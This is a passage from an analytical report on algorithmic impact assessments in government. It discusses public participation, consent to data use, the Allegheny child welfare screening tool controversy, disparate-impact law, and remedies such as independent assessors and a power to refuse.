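Young and Kneese give journalism most of the credit, although their own organisation ran the assessment. But the article appeared before the assessment was complete, so nobody knows whether the city would have acted on the residents' concerns alone. The discussions did suggest a more acceptable use for the software. Arias, of US Ignite, describes a data hub that could later support AI detection across the city. Each new object the software learns to recognise could raise the old concerns again, and the toolkit allows for repeated sessions as a project changes.

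Data & Society ran two other early trials, one of a South African chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence and one of a San Francisco company's wellness products. *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that participants warned that survivors could be retraumatised and that people could become dependent on wellness chatbots. They did not need technical training to question whether automation suited the problem. The summary doesn't state how many people took part or whether either organisation changed its product.

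### Asking before the contract

Agencies often consult people only after choosing a supplier. By then officials have spent money and made promises, and residents can usually change only details. In Amsterdam, for example, the clients' council first heard about Smart Check two years after the city began designing it.

One remedy is to tie the assessment to purchasing. The City of San José requires a review of every technology purchase and an impact assessment for medium- and high-risk proposals. Staff can complete such a review without consulting residents, so it needs a public step as well. Data & Society recommends talking to residents when the agency first defines the problem, or when it asks suppliers what they can offer. For example, if residents worry about towing, the agency can ask each supplier whether the software stores number plates and who can see them.

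The NHS assessment starts only when developers apply for data, and by then some will already have a working model. But developers value the hospitals' images, and the committee can withhold the images until it gets a satisfactory answer.

That bargaining power also helps with trade secrecy. Companies told the Ada Lovelace Institute they worried about publishing commercially sensitive information. The institute's template avoids most of this problem because applicants describe the system's purpose, data, outputs and users without revealing code or detailed technical features. A patient can use that description to ask what happens if the software misses a tumour, but not to check how often it does. A public buyer should therefore also require the supplier's test results in the contract.

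### Paying people and explaining the system

Officials and suppliers discuss a system during paid working hours, while residents often give up an evening or a shift. Residents with the least spare time and money are the most likely to stay away. Both designs include payment for participants, and Data & Society adds childcare and interpreters. An agency that pays benefit recipients should check that the money won't reduce their benefits.

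Public participation also creates work for community organisations, which find the participants, explain the project and deal with any anger afterwards. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between such organisations and AI teams, argues that judging a partnership requires knowing whether it meets the organisation's own needs. A housing charity, for example, might want help with its waiting list more than training in computer vision.

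Small companies can also find public participation hard. One interviewee asked the Ada Lovelace Institute why patients would want to talk to a small company. The institute had planned for applicants to run their own workshops, but it gave the task to the NHS because many applicants lacked the money or skills. It also feared that applicants would play down what panellists said.

Technical language excludes people even when they are paid to attend. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) describes a "crisis of legibility" in the regulation of algorithms. To address it, the paper offers plain-language aids, developed with a US civil rights organisation and its partners, for recognising different kinds of system and their risks. In the NHS design, independent experts are present to answer panellists' questions without arguing for or against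 the application.

An introductory lecture can also influence what people say. If an agency explains AI only through examples of potholes and faster permits, participants may not think of policing. Data & Society suggests that a community organisation present the session jointly with the agency, and the organisation can then add its own examples.

### Fear and the power to refuse

People who depend on an agency may be afraid to criticise it. A mother whose benefits are under investigation will probably not describe her treatment in front of the investigators' colleagues. Someone living in a van in San José would have had good reason to avoid a meeting about software that detects lived-in vans.

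Young and Kneese propose making most sessions public but keeping some private for the people most at risk. Agencies can also let a community organisation collect accounts and pass them on without names. Recording a session makes the notes more accurate, but participants should be able to refuse to be recorded.

In *Artificial intelligence and consent*, Varon and Peña argue that the same imbalance undermines the consent forms agencies use to collect data. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as when a patient agrees to surgery, but only if the person was able to refuse. A family that must hand over its data to get a benefit it needs to buy food cannot realistically refuse, so on this view its signature doesn't justify the use of the data.

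In Colombia, people who apply to be scored by Sisbén must agree to let the government share their data with other databases or risk losing social benefits. In Chile, families had to sign a letter of acceptance to receive help from Alerta Niñez, with no clear information about how the government would use their data. The sample letter for families who declined had them state that they knew what benefits they might be giving up.

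Another weakness of the Chilean letter is that most of the families whose data went into the model can't have signed it, because the prototype used the records of far more children than the pilot served.

Varon and Peña think the main problem with consent is that it treats a poor applicant and a government as two parties bargaining freely. Shorter privacy notices and separate choices for separate uses, which more moderate critics want, would not change that. Machine learning makes informed consent even harder, because an agency may not know how it will use the data in future. Varon and Peña draw on feminist writers on sexual consent, who consider whether a person had the power to say no as well as whether she said yes. They conclude that consent to these systems should be collective, and that people in secure positions may have a duty to refuse on behalf of those who can't.

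A means-tested benefit can't work if applicants may keep their income secret, so many governments rely on the public interest, as defined by law, instead of consent. Varon and Peña argue that officials usually decide what the public interest is without the people concerned. This is a good reason to involve recipients before the government makes the rules, but it doesn't show that every compulsory question is illegitimate.

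An agency could at least separate the data it needs to calculate a payment from the data it wants for training a fraud model. Recipients could then refuse the second use without losing their payments. However, those who refused might differ from those who agreed, and the agency would have to avoid treating refusal as suspicious.

### Who speaks for a group?

Collective decisions require somebody to speak for a group whose members may disagree. A migrant organisation led by men may not know what migrant women experience at a benefits office. Some benefit recipients want stricter fraud checks because they resent being suspected for what others do.

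The NHS panel combines individual patients with people from community organisations, such as a migrant support group. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the panel to contain a range of experience but does not expect it to represent the population statistically. Even a varied panel can produce a workshop that leaves out an important group. If three of 30 panellists are migrant women and the organisers choose ten people at random for each workshop, about 28% of workshops will include no migrant women. The organisers should therefore choose participants based on who each system would affect.

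A standing council has clearer authority than a group that officials assemble for one project, but its members can become remote from the people they represent. Many Indigenous nations have their own governments, and an agency can't replace these with a few Indigenous people in a workshop. In every case, the report should state who took part, whom they were entitled to speak for and where they disagreed. An agency that blends all the comments into one "community view" can easily leave out smaller groups within a minority.

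### Does participation find harm or excuse it?

Critics accuse some agencies of "participation washing", or using people's attendance at consultations to make a decision already taken look legitimate. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists awareness, buy-in and trust among the purposes of engagement, along with avoiding harm and supporting democratic accountability. These purposes conflict when residents reject a proposal, because an official who wants buy-in will try to change their minds even though avoiding harm may require changing the plan.

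Data & Society, which shares part of this concern, concluded from its trials that assessments may become symbolic unless a regulator or institution has committed to act on them. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026), a paper on AI in medicine, proposes publishing a summary of people's main concerns, the institution's responses and how public input affected the final decision. This would make an empty exercise easier to spot, because an agency would have to disclose when public input had changed nothing.

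The case for participation is that affected people notice harms that experts overlook. Data & Society argues that technical audits alone would have missed the risk of criminalising homelessness in San José. That is probably true of an audit that only counts errors, because software could recognise every tent correctly and still lead to evictions. But the city's privacy staff had expected such objections, so it is less clear that experts in general would have missed the risk.

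Participants can also change what developers try to predict. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026) describes work with people in east London who have several long-term illnesses. Researchers usually build models to predict disease or future prescriptions, but the participants were more interested in understanding and forecasting periods when they would be well. Testing a model for errors would not have suggested this change. The researchers plan to use some of the group's priorities in future models, but say they are still working out how.

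The NHS design could supply better evidence on this dispute. Applicants list the harms they expect before the workshop, and panellists then write their own list. Comparing the two lists would show what the panellists added, and comparing the original plan with the revised one would show what the applicants changed. If panels regularly found serious new harms and applicants regularly ignored them, the comparisons would support both the case for participation and its critics' complaint.

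### Making participation compulsory in EU assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act lets a deployer assess the effects on people's rights without speaking to any of those people. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) propose changing this. They wrote the paper for CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, together with a coalition of organisations that campaign on AI.

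Under these proposals, the deployer would discuss the system with affected groups, specialists in the field and experts on fundamental rights, respond to their concerns and give reasons for its decisions. The project could be stopped at any point, and the deployer would be expected to stop it if the system crossed a red line or if the deployer could not show that a restriction of rights was proportionate. Outsiders could read the record and challenge the result, and regulators would review assessments before harm occurred. Russo Botero and Scott accept that all this needs extra funding.

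Participation would have a small direct cost for the Dutch town in the earlier example. Paying ten benefit recipients €25 an hour for six hours each, to cover an introduction, a workshop and written comments, would cost €1,500. Finding enough people would be harder if hundreds of towns held separate workshops. Towns with similar systems could share a panel, as applicants do in the NHS design, as long as each town also checked for local differences. Police forces could brief a small panel in confidence about systems they can't describe publicly, but its members couldn't then consult the people they represent.

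A deployer with a duty to consult can still hold a badly advertised meeting on a weekday morning. The duty to answer each concern in writing matters more, because a court or regulator can check whether the deployer has done it. The EU's draft template for these assessments could include questions about who took part and what changed. Making participation compulsory would probably require amending Article 27 or adopting national rules that go beyond it.

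Even then, the deployer would make the final decision. Giving affected people a veto would protect them better but would also let one group block a system that an elected council wants and other residents pay for. One compromise would let a panel's objection suspend the project until the council votes on it in public and explains its decision. In Amsterdam, that could have put the clients' objections before elected politicians in 2022, a year before the city tested Smart Check on real applicants.

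## Can an assessment capture structural inequality?

Structural inequality is disadvantage that arises from how institutions, markets and laws work together, and it can persist even when no single decision is biased. People on a public panel may describe it very well, but officials then have to turn what they heard into something they can record and compare, and their record can leave out part of the harm.

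### Impacts and harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, stress that an impact is only a measure that institutions have agreed to use as a stand-in for harm. For example, assessors studying a factory's effect on a river estimate pollutant levels, not the illnesses or spoiled crops. Authorities once permitted levels of lead that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children, so a project could have met the limit and still harmed them.

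In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The firm listed Facebook's possible failure to remove accounts that incited violence as an impact on the right to security. Its assessment did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, although critics accused Facebook of contributing to the crisis. Still, the assessment and public pressure led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military.

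Institutions need agreed measures because they can't compare thousands of individual experiences. But an assessor can find out what an assessment missed only by doing another one, which may also miss something. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". In their view, it ends only when officials, technical experts and affected people meet in a forum that can order changes and agree that the measures are good enough.

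A measure of inequality can also improve without the harm decreasing. Suppose a child welfare agency receives reports about 1,000 Black families and 1,000 white families, and opens cases on 300 of the Black families and 200 of the white ones. After adopting a new tool, it opens cases on 300 Black families and 260 white ones. The racial gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to 4, but the agency is involved with as many Black families as before.

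Something similar happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the gap in opened cases between Black and white children narrowed because staff opened more cases on white children. Staff also investigated slightly fewer of the reports about Black children, so the result was better than in the invented example. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group, conceded that the gap had narrowed but objected to how. If an open case brings useful help, more white children received it, but if it mainly brings surveillance, the county narrowed the gap partly by harming more white children.

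### Four premises of the structural objection

The structural objection to assessments has four premises: an assessment examines one system, compares it with current practice, begins after the agency has chosen to automate, and is run by the agency that wants the system. If all four are true, an assessment can show at most that one system is no worse than the existing unequal arrangement.

Most assessments examine a single system. About half of Allegheny County's child protection reports involve a Black child, though only 13.5% of the county's population is Black. An assessment of the county's screening tool covers only what happens after someone phones in a report, so it takes that difference as given. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) accept in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that a screening tool cannot correct differences in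 who gets reported. A government could examine such differences by assessing several systems together, but it would need data that agencies rarely link.

The comparison with current practice is harder to fix, though it is a fair test of whether to switch a tool on. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), Allegheny County DHS agreed with the ethicists it had consulted that not using a more accurate tool would itself raise ethical problems. But a tool can be better than the old process and still treat people unacceptably. An assessor can also compare the tool with other alternatives, such as spending the money on families, which some participants proposed in a study of 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024). The first version of the tool cost about $1.19 million, including evaluation, or roughly $75 for each report the county received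 in 2017, which would not have changed many lives if spent on families instead. A comparison that included the cost of investigations and foster care could give a different result, though somebody would still have to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

The premise about timing is not generally true. AI Now's 2018 design starts before an agency signs a contract, and Varon and Peña first ask whether to build the system at all. The premise does hold in Allegheny, where the county asked for proposals for predictive analytics in 2014 and its ethicists then reviewed the planned tool. Timing is the easiest of the four to fix, because a government could withhold funding until the agency had compared the system with options that involve no software.

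Agencies usually run their own assessments. Metcalf and colleagues warn that organisations that judge themselves gradually define what compliance means, a process legal scholars call "legal endogeneity". Allegheny did better than most by hiring Stanford University and a consulting firm as evaluators, spending about a third of the total cost on them. But the county still wrote the terms and decided what to do with the results. A legislature could give both jobs to another body.

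### Families who pay privately

The Allegheny tool draws on 21 sources, including child welfare records, jail bookings and records of publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. It uses them to calculate a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The first version also predicted repeat reports. An investigation is the default for most families with a score of 18 or more. A supervisor can override this default, and the investigator never sees the score.

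Virginia Eubanks, who studied the tool for her book *Automating Inequality*, objects that its data cover families who use public services but not those who pay for help privately. If two mothers have the same depression, but one is treated through a public programme and the other through private insurance, only the first has a record that can affect her score. Eubanks (2018) quotes a county official, Erin Dalton, who said, "We definitely oversample the poor," but thought the data could still help protect children.

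The county replied that receiving public benefits lowers the score for 45% of families. Eubanks inferred that receiving benefits raises the score for the other 55%, although it may make no difference for some of them. Neither figure settles her main point, which is about families with no records. About 10% of reports got no score because the county had too little data. Staff investigated 23% of unscored reports, compared with 41% of all reports and 31% of those with low scores. This difference doesn't prove bias, since some unscored families may really have been at lower risk, but it is what we would expect if she were right.

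Eubanks also objects to what the model predicts. In a passage quoted in a letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018), she writes that the model confuses "parenting while poor with poor parenting". Metcalf and colleagues extend this objection, arguing that the model is circular because it uses an unfair system's records to predict what the same system will do next. The county answers that a judge hears lawyers for the parents, the child and the county before deciding whether to remove the child. This gives families some protection, but judges see only the families the agency brings to them.

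Hospital records are better evidence because the child welfare agency doesn't create them. Among children with the highest score, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. The score therefore does contain information about real danger. But this comparison covers only children someone had reported, so it can't show whether the tool overlooks equally endangered children in wealthier homes.

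The two sides also disagree about overrides. Supervisors dismissed about 30% of the reports with the highest scores. Eubanks saw this as a sign of a high error rate, but the dismissals show only that supervisors disagreed with the tool. The county argues that its staff were less reliable without the tool, since they had dismissed about one in four of the reports the model would have rated highest and investigated 48% of those it would have rated lowest. That comparison partly assumes that the model's ratings are right.

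Eubanks had one complaint that the county could easily fix. In 2018 it published the list of variables but refused to give her their weights. By September 2020 the weights were available on request, according to the *Allegheny County Department of Human Services Response to Independent Reviews* (2020).

### Later evidence on race

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%. The removals estimate uses abuse reports as a comparison group, because staff must investigate them whatever the score. It is only weakly significant, though a simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar result. The investigation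 gap later widened again overall, but the reduction lasted among high-risk reports.

Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The researchers' draft, which the county cited in its 2024 review of the evidence, estimated that the tool cut the investigation gap among the highest-risk reports by 83%, but the published figure is 65%. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) notes that the earlier Stanford evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups.

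The published study also compares mistakes before and after the tool was introduced. It counts a case as missed when staff dismissed a report but a child was in foster care within six months.

| Share of reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, white children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Missed cases, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated but no removal, white children | 37.0% | 35.6% |
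| Investigated but no removal, Black children | 42.8% | 41.2% |

All four figures improved, though other changes in the county may have contributed. Missed cases fell by about 0.3 points for both Black and white children. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2 before the tool to 2.3 afterwards, so an assessor who looked only at the ratio would report that this disparity had grown. Among the highest-risk reports, the share that led to an investigation but no removal went up, probably because staff investigated more of these reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues think those families may still have benefited from services, but they cannot confirm this with their data.

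Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, covering 4,681 reports. The trial belongs to a research programme led by two of the Allegheny developers. Some teams of social workers could see the score when they discussed a family, and children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. The teams did not investigate more families overall. They investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but only 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

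The trial is the best evidence in the tools' favour because it measured admissions for injury, which are much closer to actual harm than gaps in investigation rates are. It also partly supports Eubanks. In simulations, following the score alone would have put more low-income families under investigation than the social workers did. The difference in harm between poor and other children appeared to halve when workers had the score, but this result was not statistically significant.

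None of these studies tests what Eubanks says about missing records. An assessor could test it by taking reports with similar allegations and comparing later injuries to children in families with and without public records. Eubanks would be right if children in families without records were hurt just as often but staff investigated those families less.

### Class and the dispute over disparate impact

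Even if Eubanks is right, poor families may have no legal claim. Most research on algorithmic fairness in the United States compares groups protected by Title VII, and Metcalf and colleagues call those categories incomplete. Class is not one of the categories, and Britain's equality duty also leaves it out.

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of poor families and 5% of other families, whatever their race. If 40% of Black families and 20% of white families are poor, the tool will wrongly flag 11% of Black families and 8% of white ones. Lawyers could challenge the 3-point gap by race, but discrimination law would generally give them no direct way to challenge the 15-point gap by class. In a county where Black and white families were equally likely to be poor, the racial gap would disappear and the class gap would remain.

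A challenge to the racial gap would rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without justification. The challenger does not have to prove that the agency meant to discriminate. The doctrine therefore suits software, which has no intentions and may not use race at all. Critics say it pushes institutions to balance their results by race to avoid being sued. Defenders reply that an institution can keep a rule if there is a good reason for it and no alternative would do less harm.

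In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The attorneys general of fourteen states, including Massachusetts, responded in September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact protections in federal and state law remain enforceable. The guidance creates no new rights, and the characteristics it lists do not include class.

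In late 2026, people's protection in practice therefore depends more on their state and on whether they can bring a case themselves. Pennsylvania and Colorado, where these child welfare tools are in use, are not among the fourteen states. Their laws may still offer protection, but an agency that expects no federal enforcement has less reason to look for disparities, and the federal government's own assessment rules no longer include a separate step for finding them. The attorneys general recommend that institutions keep collecting the data.

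### The case for a limited procedure

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst defends assessments but has modest expectations of them. Assessments aim to make developers think about harm early and to record what they decided and why. Selbst expects the first aim to succeed only in organisations that already feel a social obligation. The second can succeed even in an organisation that merely wants to comply, because the public and lawmakers learn how developers make these choices. Assessments can also slow a project down and give the public a chance to comment.

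Selbst writes mainly about private companies, but the argument applies at least as well to public agencies, which answer to courts and elected councils. When Edward Bridges sued South Wales Police over facial recognition, its thin equality assessment helped him show that the force had not checked for bias.

Allegheny's documents had a similar use. The developers published a detailed account of how they built the tool, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined their design choices in *The Devil is in the Details*. The auditors found that the tool could rate households with disabled residents as higher risk, and that other designs could have been less discriminatory with almost no loss of accuracy. According to the ACLU of Florida, the auditors asked the county and the developers to comment on the paper and never received a response.

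Critics can use a record as evidence, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer them. Publicity sometimes pressures organizations to respond. A follow-up to the Gender Shades study found that the face analysis products the study had tested were significantly less biased than products nobody had audited. Publicity may have less effect on county agencies, since few of them have as much reason as a large technology company to worry about their reputation.

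Selbst accepts that assessments may be the wrong choice in some cases. Facial recognition may need stricter rules straight away, and a legislature that passes a weak law may not return to the subject for years. A completed assessment can also make a system look safer than it is, especially if readers assume it covers every harm. These are good reasons to state clearly what an assessment left out, but without assessments critics would often have less information.

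### Three remedies

| Remedy | What it would add | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative assessment | Evidence of how several systems together affect the same people | Needs linked personal records |
| Independent assessors | Findings that the agency can't shape | No power to make the agency act |
| Power to refuse | A real chance of stopping or changing a system | Could block a system that helps people |

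A cumulative assessment examines several systems together, because assessing each one alone can miss their combined effect. Suppose four agencies each use a tool that wrongly flags 8% of poor families and 4% of other families for investigation. Each agency might consider a 4-point gap tolerable. If the errors are unrelated, 28% of poor families and 15% of others will be wrongly flagged at least once, a gap of 13 points. If all four tools use the same records, they may instead wrongly flag the same families, so that 8% of poor families face four mistaken investigations. None of the four agencies would see either pattern in its own results.

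Allegheny could look for such patterns because it already links its records. Most governments would have to build a similar database first, and people who object to surveillance of the poor would have good reason to oppose that too. Surveying volunteers about which agencies had investigated them would be less exact but much less intrusive.

Independent assessors are easier to arrange. Allegheny County hired Eticas to write an algorithmic impact assessment of its model for predicting homelessness. *Allegheny County Department of Human Services' Response to Eticas' report* (2020) reports that Eticas wanted future assessments to check whether the model under-protected women. An assessor chosen and paid by another body would be freer to say that a model should not exist. But even independent assessors can miss the same things as the agency if they examine only the question they are given.

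A power to refuse would do the most to address structural inequality, because it would let someone reject the decision to automate as well as the design. Without it, an agency is free to adopt only the advice it likes, as Amsterdam did with its clients' council over Smart Check. Public concern has sometimes had the same effect as a refusal. According to the Associated Press, Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, partly over worries about racial equity, and Illinois also dropped one.

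Supporters of refusal should account for the harm it can do. If the Colorado results hold elsewhere, some children will be injured because their state rejected a tool. Refusal also leaves the old process in place, and in Allegheny that process had the larger racial gap. The body with the power to refuse a system should therefore have to give reasons and compare the system with the human decisions it would replace. It should also be able to order changes to those decisions.

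Of the three, the power to refuse should come first where a mistake can lead to someone losing their home, income or children, since better evidence changes little if the agency can ignore it. But a body that refused the Allegheny tool could spare poor families a score without being able to raise their incomes, which only governments and employers could do. That limit matters because recent studies cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that poverty is a cause of child maltreatment as well as a correlate.
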